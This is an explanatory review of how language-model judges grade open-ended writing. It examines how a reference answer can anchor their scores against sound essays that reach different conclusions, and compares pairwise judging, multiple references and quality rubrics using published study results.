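# Judging open-ended writing without anchoring on a reference answer: comparisons in pairs, several references, and rubrics for quality

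## How a language model grades writing, and how a reference can mislead it

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model grade text. The model, or judge, reads an essay, argument or story written by a person or another model and scores it, or it reads two texts and picks the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, because human graders were too slow and expensive for the volume of text that chatbots produce. Developers now use judges to rank and train models, and legal educators have begun to try them on exam scripts.

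A program can easily grade a question that has one right answer, but open-ended writing has no single right answer to check for. In *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey of the field, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that even a news summary can be good in many different wordings, and that several standards of quality apply to it at once. An essay on a disputed question is even harder to grade, because two good essays may reach opposite conclusions. To deal with this, designers often show the judge a sample of a good answer, called the reference, but the judge may then mark down good work that differs from it.

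### What the judge receives and what it returns

A judge is usually an ordinary chat model with a carefully written prompt. Gao and colleagues divide such prompts into five elements: the instructions, the material to read, the criteria, the form of the verdict (such as a score or a choice between texts) and sometimes a role for the model to play. The material includes the text to grade and usually the task given to its writer. Designers add a source document or a reference if they think the judge needs it. Because the judge replies in text, they also ask for a fixed format that a program can read. For example, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that give the judge a task, an answer and a list of criteria, and require a score from 0 to 5, a yes-or-no decision on accepting the answer, and a rationale.

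A pointwise judge scores each text on its own. A pairwise judge compares two texts for the same task and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. If J is the judge, q the task and c a text, a pointwise judge computes J(q, c), which is a number, and a pairwise judge computes J(q, c₁, c₂), which is 1 or 2 if there is no tie. A reference r is one more input, giving J(q, r, c) or J(q, r, c₁, c₂). A judge whose prompt has no reference is called reference-free. Either kind of judge can therefore work with or without a reference, and a pairwise judge can rely on one as much as a pointwise judge can.

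Zheng and colleagues describe drawbacks of both formats. In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so four essays make six pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring scales better, but it can miss small differences between two texts, and its scores may shift if the judge model changes. Pairwise judges also tend to favour a text for its position in the prompt, often the first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if the same text wins both times.

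### One question, four essays

Suppose the task is to write an essay on whether one must keep a promise to someone who has died. The reference essay argues that one must, since death can hardly cancel a promise when people often ask for promises precisely to settle what happens after they die.

There are four essays to grade. Essay A makes the same case as the reference, and does so well. Essay B takes the same side but mostly asserts it, and ignores the obvious objections. Essay C argues soundly for the opposite answer, on the grounds that a promise gives one person a claim on another, only the person holding the claim can press or waive it, and after the death a breach would wrong nobody. Essay D is poor because it wanders, contradicts itself and never settles on an answer.

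Two judges score the essays out of ten, one for likeness to the reference and the other for quality. The scores are fictional.

| Essay | Likeness judge | Quality judge |
|---|---|---|
| A: repeats the reference well | 9 | 8 |
| B: repeats the reference weakly | 7 | 5 |
| C: argues soundly for the opposite answer | 4 | 9 |
| D: poor | 4 | 2 |

The likeness judge is an extreme case, since few designers would ask for likeness alone. But a judge told to assess quality may also start rewarding likeness once a reference is in the prompt. Anchoring is this shift in the judge's scores in favour of whatever resembles the reference, beyond what quality warrants. If the reference is a good essay, many good essays will resemble it, so A's high mark is not a sign of anchoring, but C's 4 and B's 7 are.

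The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman used it for the pull of an initial number on people's estimates, even when the number comes from a wheel of fortune. Kapetanovic and colleagues apply it to judges in nearly the same sense, with an earlier score as the anchor. Other researchers use "anchor" for a point of comparison they chose deliberately. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), it means one fixed model whose answers the judge compares with those of every other model. In *SurveyEval*, Zhao et al. (2025) give the judge a human-written survey article as a "high-quality anchor", so that it has something more concrete than abstract criteria to measure against.

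That last purpose is reasonable. A reference gives the judge a target for correctness and coverage, and it can counteract a bias toward long or rambling answers, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) notes. In many tests it also raises agreement with human raters. Its effect depends heavily on how the prompt tells the judge to use it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one pairwise prompt that discourages content beyond the reference, and another that asks the judge to "determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference". They designed both to check how well chatbots follow instructions, where extra content is often padding. The second prompt would, by design, favour B over C on the promise essays.

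### Rubrics, and two kinds of criterion

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which a judge scores a text. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, calls a rubric analytic when it breaks the expected answer into criteria with their own points or levels, and instance-specific when its author wrote it for one task. Many current rubrics require only a yes or no on each criterion. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this is because the judge then needs neither a second text for comparison nor a well-calibrated sense of what a 7 means. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria met to get the score.

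The content of the criteria matters more here than their format. A quality criterion measures how well a text argues or reads, whatever it concludes. For example, both A and C could meet the criterion "The essay answers the strongest objection to its own position". A conclusion criterion gives credit only for a particular answer or point, such as "The essay concludes that the promise still binds". If that criterion is worth three points out of ten, C cannot score above seven however well it argues, while B gets the three points for its first sentence. Nagl similarly complains that legal rubrics that credit bare results penalise defensible alternatives and reward guessing.

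Conclusion criteria are appropriate when a question has one right answer. If a question asks what year a treaty came into force, an elegant argument for the wrong year deserves no credit. These criteria do harm where informed people disagree, or where a good answer can take a route the rubric's author did not foresee. Many rubrics mix conclusion criteria with criteria for quality. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, the judge scores ten dimensions, including whether the result is correct and how well the writer applies the law to the facts.

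### Strict errors, lenient errors and agreement

A judge makes a strict error when it rejects a good answer and a lenient error when it accepts a bad one. If the pass mark is six and the quality scores are taken as the truth, the likeness judge makes a strict error by failing C and a lenient error by passing B. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, define the same errors without a pass mark, for scores between 0 and 1. Their strict error is the average shortfall from 1 on correct answers, and their lenient error is the average score of incorrect answers. They work with factual questions, where incomplete lists of reference answers lead mostly to strict errors. With essays, someone first has to decide which ones are good, normally a panel of human raters.

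Researchers therefore test a judge by its agreement with people, and three measures recur:

- Percentage agreement is the share of texts, or pairs of texts, on which the judge and a human give the same verdict.
- Correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores, with 1 for a perfect straight-line match.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement left over after subtracting what luck would produce, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

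These measures can give quite different results for the same judge. Nagl observes that a correlation of 1 is possible even if every grade is three points too high, which is harmless in a ranking but can change who passes an exam. Percentage agreement can make a judge look better than it is when one verdict is common. If a judge and a human each pass 90 essays out of 100 independently of each other, they will still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement with the formula (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 90 essays, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For scores on a scale, a weighted version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

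These figures mean little without knowing how well the human raters agree with each other. By the usual standard, which *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) states explicitly, a judge is reliable when it agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves. Human raters can disagree widely about essays, so a judge can meet this standard even if it often disagrees with them.

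High agreement with human raters can also hide anchoring. Suppose the raters in the running example gave exactly the same scores as the quality judge. The likeness judge's scores would then correlate with theirs at 0.99 on essays A, B and D, but at only 0.30 once essay C is added, because C is the one good essay that departs from the reference. A test set with few such essays will barely show anchoring, however large it is, so high agreement on it is weak evidence that the judge treats unusual arguments fairly.

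### When the score becomes a training signal

A biased grade does more damage when a model learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes answers, the judge gives each answer a number (the reward), and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. With a rubric, the reward is the judge's score against the criteria, reduced to one number.

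A widely used procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to the same question and rewards each one relative to the others. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions on which the rewards barely vary, and they dropped that step. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still recommends subtracting the mean without dividing.

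Suppose the four essays are one such group. Both judges' scores average 6. Subtracting that average turns the likeness judge's scores of 9, 7, 4 and 4 into training signals of +3, +1, −2 and −2, and the quality judge's scores of 8, 5, 9 and 2 into +2, −1, +3 and −4.

Under the likeness judge, C gets −2, the same as D. Training therefore pushes the policy away from C, a sound argument for the unexpected answer, as strongly as from D, a muddle, and pushes it slightly toward B, a weak essay on the approved side. Under the quality judge, C gets +3, the highest of the four, and B's score falls. Restoring the division by the standard deviation would change the size of these numbers but not their signs, and C would still tie with D under the likeness judge. One update changes a policy only slightly, but over many updates on questions like this one, the likeness judge would train the policy to stop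 writing essays like C, and then no judge could reward them.

### Four designs

Researchers and examiners have come up with four main ways of keeping essays like C from losing marks they deserve.

- The judge compares two texts with no reference in the prompt, which removes the sample answer that could anchor it.
- The judge sees several references that differ from one another, so that it does not mistake one good answer for the only one.
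- The judge scores qualities instead of conclusions, using a rubric of quality criteria, so that an essay does not lose marks for the side it takes.
- The judge keeps its single reference, but the prompt warns that the reference is not exhaustive, so that it does not count a sound point as an error merely because the reference lacks it.

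## The same judges with and without a reference

Removing the reference keeps a judge from anchoring on it, but also removes any useful information it contained. Shi and colleagues measured that loss by giving the same judges the same pairs of texts with and without a reference. With carefully worded instructions, the reference raised agreement with human raters by about five percentage points. This is probably the strongest evidence against dropping references. How far it applies to essays and arguments depends on which judges improved and what kinds of text they compared.

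### Earlier tests found modest gains

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of chatbot answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with the correct labels 77.2% of the time. A short list of general rules, such as to check first whether an answer honestly carries out the instruction, raised its agreement to 83.7%. Having GPT-4 also write its own answer first and use it as a reference while judging raised agreement to 85.2%, a gain about a quarter as large as the one from the rules.

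*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used references written by people. It collected 1,752 pairs of answers to eleven kinds of task, and four annotators labelled each pair without seeing the reference. Adding the reference to the prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with the annotators from 59.4% to 62.6%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, from 66.2% to 67.9%. (The annotators agreed with one another 67.0% of the time on the same measure.) Agreement fell for the smallest of the four judges, from 58.7% to 56.8%. Lyu and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain level of ability to use a reference.

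These averages combine very different results across tasks. With the human reference, Llama-3.1-70B gained 8.2 points on closed questions, where the answer is in a supplied passage, but lost 2.8 points on brainstorming and 3.2 on open questions. In the category closest to creative writing, which includes requests such as a poem about tacos, Llama-3.1-70B gained 6.2 points, while the other three judges lost between 0.8 and 3.0.

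### Eleven judges and seven prompts

Shi and colleagues suspected that the earlier gains were small because the prompts gave the judge little guidance on how to use the reference. They tested eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as pairwise judges on 1,385 pairs from five human-labelled datasets. Two of these are the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar, and a third is a subset of HREF. The other two are MT-Bench, which contains chatbot conversations covering writing and role-play as well as mathematics and coding, and InstruSum, which contains summaries written to detailed instructions.

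GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the eleven judges, wrote the references. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and its score is the percentage of its verdicts that match the human label. Guessing would score about 50%. Shi and colleagues also ran GPT-4o as a judge, with its own answers as references.

| Prompt | Eleven open judges | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar prompt, no reference | 72.3 | 86.9 |
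| HREF prompt, no reference | 72.5 | 83.2 |
| New prompt, no reference | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar prompt with a reference | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| HREF prompt with a reference | 74.8 | 84.8 |
| "Closest match wins" | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Explicit guidance | 79.1 | 87.6 |

Adding a reference to the LLMBar prompt improved the open judges by 1.7 points, and adding one to the HREF prompt improved them by 2.3. The two new reference prompts did much better. "Closest match wins" asks the judge to pick the answer most similar to the reference. The explicit-guidance prompt, which Shi and colleagues call RefEval, still asks which answer is better but explains how the judge should use the reference to decide.

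They report a headline gain of 6.8 points, from 72.3 to 79.1. This slightly overstates the effect of the reference, because the explicit-guidance prompt also contains general advice on accuracy and brevity that the LLMBar prompt lacks. Their reference-free prompt contains nearly the same advice, so the 5.4-point gain over that prompt is a fairer estimate of what the reference adds.

On MT-Bench, even this gain depends on which reference-free prompt is used for comparison. Explicit guidance scored 76.7%, compared with 70.9% for the new reference-free prompt and 76.5% for the older HREF prompt, which also used no reference. For the two largest open judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, agreement was lower with explicit guidance (79.5%) than with the new reference-free prompt (81.1%), though this difference may be noise because the dataset has only 200 pairs.

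Shi and colleagues also tried a milder wording, in which the reference "can help inform your judgment" and the judge asks whether each answer is similarly effective. This reads more like what an essay marker would want. The open judges scored 75.2% with it, nearly four points below their score with explicit guidance. With GPT-4o, the gap was half a point (87.1% against 87.6%). It seems that weak judges need firm instructions about the reference and a strong one can do almost as well with loose ones, though no experiment isolates the effect of any single rule.

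The gain also appears in pointwise judging. Shi and colleagues had judges score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted the higher score as the winner. A reference with explicit guidance raised the open judges from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. The baseline prompt was adapted from LLMBar, so part of the improvement may again come from the extra guidance.

### Weak judges gain most

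The gains varied widely between judges. Compared with the new reference-free prompt, explicit guidance raised Mistral-Nemo from 63.7% to 73.2%, Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 71.8% to 79.4%. Judges that were already good generally gained much less. Qwen-2.5-72B rose from 83.4% to 84.6% and Llama-3.1-70B from 85.6% to 85.9%, while Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B were exceptions, as both started above 80% and still gained almost five points. An appendix to the paper describes the improvement as statistically significant for every model, but Qwen-2.5-14B did not improve, and the paper's own test finds no significant difference for Llama-3.1-70B.

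The most likely explanation is that the reference supplies knowledge. A small model that cannot work out the answer to a question can still check two answers against a correct one. GPT-4o gained only 0.8 points from references it wrote itself, which gave it no new knowledge. Results with references from models weaker than the judge also support this explanation. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% with no reference, 83.4% with references from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

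The "closest match wins" instruction raised the open judges' agreement by four points but lowered GPT-4o's from 86.8% to 84.6%. Picking the response most like a good answer therefore works better than relying on a weak judge's own opinion, but worse than relying on a strong judge's, even on datasets where good answers tend to look alike.

Shi and colleagues argue that strong judges can still benefit when people improve the references, but their evidence is thin. They picked 23 pairs from the adversarial part of LLMBar that GPT-4o had judged wrongly even with a reference, and one of the team rewrote those references without seeing the answers being compared. GPT-4o's agreement on the adversarial part then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and three other judges gained just under two points each. But because the pairs were chosen for GPT-4o's mistakes, it had little room to do worse on them, so some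 improvement was likely however good the editing was. A random sample of pairs would have been a fairer test.

### What the best prompt would do to essay C

The explicit-guidance prompt describes the reference as "effective and factually correct". Under this prompt, the judge has to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each answer matches it. The prompt also discourages extra content, which is often padding in chatbot answers.

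In the promise example, suppose the judge has to choose between B, the weak essay on the reference's side, and C, the sound one against it. C contradicts a text that the judge has just been told is factually correct, and its central argument counts as extraneous because it isn't in the reference. B adds little to the reference and reaches the same conclusion. The instructions about the reference all favour B, so the judge's own sense of quality is the only remaining reason to choose C.

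The five datasets were unlikely to reveal this problem because their makers built them to measure something else. Zeng and colleagues wanted pairs with an objectively better answer, so they rewrote or discarded pairs where the preference was a matter of taste. For much of the adversarial part, they produced the bad answer by giving a model a related but different instruction. That answer may be polished, but it answers the wrong question, which a judge can easily see by comparing it with a reference that answers the right one. In these pairs, a difference from the reference is therefore a sign of failure.

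Shi and colleagues narrowed the material further by keeping only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed and removing ties from MT-Bench. From HREF they took five of the eleven task categories. They left out summarisation because it overlapped with InstruSum, and brainstorming and open questions partly because of their "more subjective nature". These are defensible ways to get clean labels, but in HREF's own results, the human reference had raised Llama-3.1-70B's agreement in all five categories they kept and lowered it in four of the six they left out.

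With the "closest match wins" prompt, which told them to look for similarity to the reference, the open judges reached 77.7%, higher than with any reference-free prompt in the test. That could only happen if the better answer in the data was usually also the one more similar to the reference.

A made-up example shows how much can be missing from such data. Suppose a judge with a reference picks the better text 90% of the time when that text is the closer of the two to the reference, but only 10% of the time when it is not. A judge without a reference is right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair. If the better text is the less similar one in one pair out of twenty, the judge with the reference scores 86% overall, six points higher than the other judge, even though it picks the worse text in 90% of those pairs. The judge without a reference would score higher overall only if such pairs made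 up more than one in eight.

Shi and colleagues also found that giving the eleven judges a reference raised their agreement with one another from 76.6% to 81.4% of cases. They take this as a sign that references give judges a shared grounding. Anchoring could equally explain the increase, since judges that all lean towards the same reference will agree more often, whether or not they are right.

### Training with the judge's verdicts

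The second half of the study tests whether better verdicts lead to better training. Shi and colleagues started from two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, write references for 60,000 instructions. This cost about $40.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the references directly. In the second, it wrote five answers to each instruction and then acted as its own judge, comparing all ten possible pairs to find the best and the worst of the five. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the best answer more likely and the worst one less likely. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimises

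−log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and p₀ the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as w gains probability relative to l.

Shi and colleagues ran the second stage once with a reference-free judge and once with the explicit-guidance prompt. They also tried ROUGE, a cruder reward that counts the words and word pairs an answer shares with the reference. They then scored the trained models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a GPT-4-class judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

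| Model | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitation | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then ROUGE as reward | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Adding the reference to the judge's prompt raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. The models had already learned by imitating the same references, so the experiment does not compare training with references to training without them. Using word overlap with the reference as the reward did worse than the reference-free judge in every column, so the reference helped only when combined with a judge's assessment.

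In a repeat with weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, the results for Llama differed sharply between the two benchmarks. The judge with a reference beat the reference-free judge by 16.6 points on Arena-Hard (58.3 against 41.7) but by only 1.8 on AlpacaEval (44.4 against 42.6). Arena-Hard leans towards coding and mathematics, while AlpacaEval has more open-ended instructions.

Shi and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they sorted the main experiment's instructions by type. With a reference, both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics. The Llama model also improved considerably on creative tasks, but the Qwen model improved less. Shi and colleagues suggest that using a reference well on an open-ended task takes more prior training than the Qwen model had received. A sample story may also be less useful for judging other stories than a working program is for judging other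 programs.

A higher score on either benchmark means that another language model preferred the answers more often. Neither benchmark measures originality or whether the answers have grown more alike, which is a real possibility when a policy first imitates DeepSeek-V3 and then learns from a judge that favours answers close to DeepSeek-V3's.

### How far the results carry over to newer judges

Shi and colleagues presented their work at a 2026 conference, but the eleven open judges date from 2024. The findings probably still hold for small judges. *VERA* (2026), a method for training judges, reaches about 65% on LLMBar's adversarial part with an 8-billion-parameter model and 70% with a 14-billion-parameter one. GPT-4 scored 82.8% in 2023 with rules, criteria and a reference it wrote itself. Developers who use small judges to save money can therefore still gain a lot from a good reference.

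Newer judges still need a reference when a question has one right answer that they cannot work out themselves. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which uses numerical questions about a type of solar cell, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the correct verdict 99.4% of the time when it had the answer key, for a kappa of 0.98. With passages from the scientific literature instead of the key, frontier judges reached a kappa of only 0.58. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), whose judges include GPT-5.5, also reports significant gains from references on legal questions, and attributes them to the fact that statutes and precedents largely settle the answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a correct reference improved judging on single-answer questions but made it worse on news summaries, where many answers are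 acceptable.

None of these newer tests has a judge grade arguments, so applying their results to essays is an inference. If a reference helps mainly by supplying facts that the judge lacks, it should help a strong judge little with an essay on a disputed question, because facts seldom separate good essays from bad ones there. In that case, GPT-4o's gain of 0.8 points is a better guide than the average of 5.4. A strong judge may also give a reference less weight than the prompt tells it to. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that even strong judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with the answer they would otherwise give, at least on factual questions. This could help Essay C only if the judge would favor its view anyway.

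A reference can also calibrate a judge's scores during training without directly rewarding likeness. In *QUEST* (2026), a project that trains research agents to write long reports, a small judge scores the agent's report and a reference report separately against the same rubric. The agent's report can score higher than the reference even if its structure or style differs. In an early trial without the reference, roughly half of the reports scored close to 1, so the scores did little to distinguish them for training.

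## When a reference helps and when it harms

If a reference helps mainly by supplying facts, it should matter most when the judge could not have answered the question on its own. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* on questions with one right answer and found a very large effect. There is less evidence for tasks with many good answers, and some of it suggests the opposite.

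### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues recruited financial professionals to write 160 questions on business and finance, each with a full worked answer. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench but left out its open-ended ones, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

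Five of the six models then judged the answers. Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: human reference |
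|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer, but every judge reached at least 0.56 when given a human-written one.

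A judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a human-written reference. When GPT-4o compared two answers to a question it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, though the margins of error just overlap. GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked nearly as well as human-written ones (0.61 against 0.69, averaged over the judges). Checking matters because 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

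These judges date from 2024, but Claude Opus 5.5 also did worse without the answer key. On the solar-cell questions in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, its kappa fell to 0.56 when it saw only the question and the answer. Under the same condition, the kappa of two small open judges fell to about 0.1, and both ranked a system that answered from memory, and was right only 4.2% of the time, above five systems that could look things up.

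### Are judges too generous without a reference?

Several studies find that judges without a reference give too much credit. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested each judge's knowledge of its task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. In three languages, the judges tended to accept wrong answers without a reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, though that figure is not typical. On a sample with human labels, the changed verdicts generally matched the human ones.

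Scores on a scale have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested twelve judges on 5,000 prompts and found that ratings bunched near the top of the scale and varied from run to run. It attributes this to most responses looking strong when the judge sees them alone.

However, a judge that does not know the answer can evidently be too strict as well as too generous. On the solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of the correct answers without the key, compared with 2.3% with it. Without the key, it also accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers. Designers drop the reference hoping to avoid rejecting correct answers, but here dropping it greatly increased those rejections.

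### One correct summary among many

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho compared the two kinds of task directly. In the first task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to flag factual errors in machine-written summaries of news articles. People had already labelled 320 sentences as having errors and 312 as having none. Depending on the condition, the judge saw the summary alone, with the original article, with a human-written reference summary, or with both.

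They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of sound sentences that it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. They also report precision, the share of flagged sentences that contain an error.

| Shown with the summary | Sound sentences wrongly flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
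|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195, but adding a correct reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. The judge wrongly flagged more than twice as many sound sentences as it did with the article alone, even though it still had the whole article to check them against.

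Kumar and colleagues think this happened because two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so a true sentence looks unsupported if the reference omits it. They also suggest that comparing two short texts is easier for the judge than finding the right passage in a long one, though they did not test this.

A similar mistake would count heavily against essay C. But an essay judge usually has no source article for a reference to distract it from. The first and third rows of the table are a closer comparison for essays, and there the reference made little difference. The share of sentences wrongly flagged rose from 80% to 85%, which is within noise by the main scoring method. That share was already so high that it had little room to rise, so this is weak evidence either way.

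In the second task, the same judge had to pick out the made-up answers from 500 pairs of correct and made-up answers to factual questions, each with one right answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain from passage to reference is mechanical, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference. The judge caught 88% of the made-up answers with the reference and 85% with the passage, a smaller difference than in balanced accuracy.

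They conclude that a reference helps when it determines what the answer must be, and harms when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. Repeat runs gave almost the same numbers on both tasks. But the evidence of harm comes from one judge and one set of news summaries, and a second model, rather than a person, decided whether each complaint matched a labelled error.

When Kumar and colleagues hid the question as well as the reference, the judge's balanced accuracy on factual answers rose by 0.145, though they had expected it to fall. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. They suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a guess, but it fits what Krumdick and colleagues found about judges and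 the questions they get wrong. If they are right, a judge with no reference can still anchor on the essay it would have written.

### When the reference leaves out a correct answer

Feng and colleagues had people check 624 short factual answers that a model had judged against lists of reference answers. The model had accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the list was incomplete.

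One study examined 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong but the study's own annotators found correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had facts retrieved from elsewhere gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78. This doesn't quite test the effect of removing the reference, since the better judges gained new information.

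Feng and colleagues concluded from the lopsided errors that a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch often doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Their grader, FactForm, therefore accepts a match and otherwise consults a note compiled from Wikipedia without access to the answer. On new answers that counted as wrong under the references, FactForm's balanced error (the average of its strict and lenient errors) was 0.156, against 0.316 or more for judges that saw only the references. On answers that counted as right, a plain yes-or-no judge did better, with a balanced error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244.

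Only half of that lesson applies to arguments. A mismatch with the reference should count for even less, because no list can contain every sound argument. But a match isn't good evidence of quality. Essay B is weak even though it matches the reference's conclusion, and an encyclopedia note isn't enough to determine whether C is right.

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran a test that comes closer to grading arguments. They took arguments about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and rewrote each as explicit premises and a conclusion. Models saw either the premises or the conclusion and had to recover the other. A judge then matched the models' claims against those in the reference version, called the gold claims.

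The score was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Here, precision is the share of a model's claims that match a gold claim, and recall is the share of gold claims that the model recovers. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

Kierans and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that some of the lost points had little to do with moral reasoning. When a gold claim had two parts, such as that deception and promise-breaking are both wrong, models often stated the parts as separate claims. Both were correct and together covered the whole gold claim, but the judge compared each one with the gold claim separately and accepted neither, so the score was zero.

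Models also lost points for listing conclusions that weren't in the reference. The original prompt asked for every conclusion the premises supported, but the reference contained only one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the expected one, would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4, even if the other three also followed from the premises.

In a follow-up, Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to give. Claude Opus 4.5's score for recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models improved by similar amounts. This suggests a mismatch of format, though it does not isolate how much the split claims lowered the scores. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (a kappa of about 0.52). The task is also narrower than essay marking, since a model that rebuilds a known argument is supposed to arrive at the same argument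 as the reference. Even so, correct answers failed because the reference divided the argument into claims in only one way.

### Proofs and essays

Mathematical proofs lie between the two kinds of task, because the conclusion is fixed but there may be many ways to prove it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, which experts scored from 0 to 7. Six models then scored the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the marking schemes from the reference solutions, assigning points to each step and sometimes to alternative proofs.

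| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
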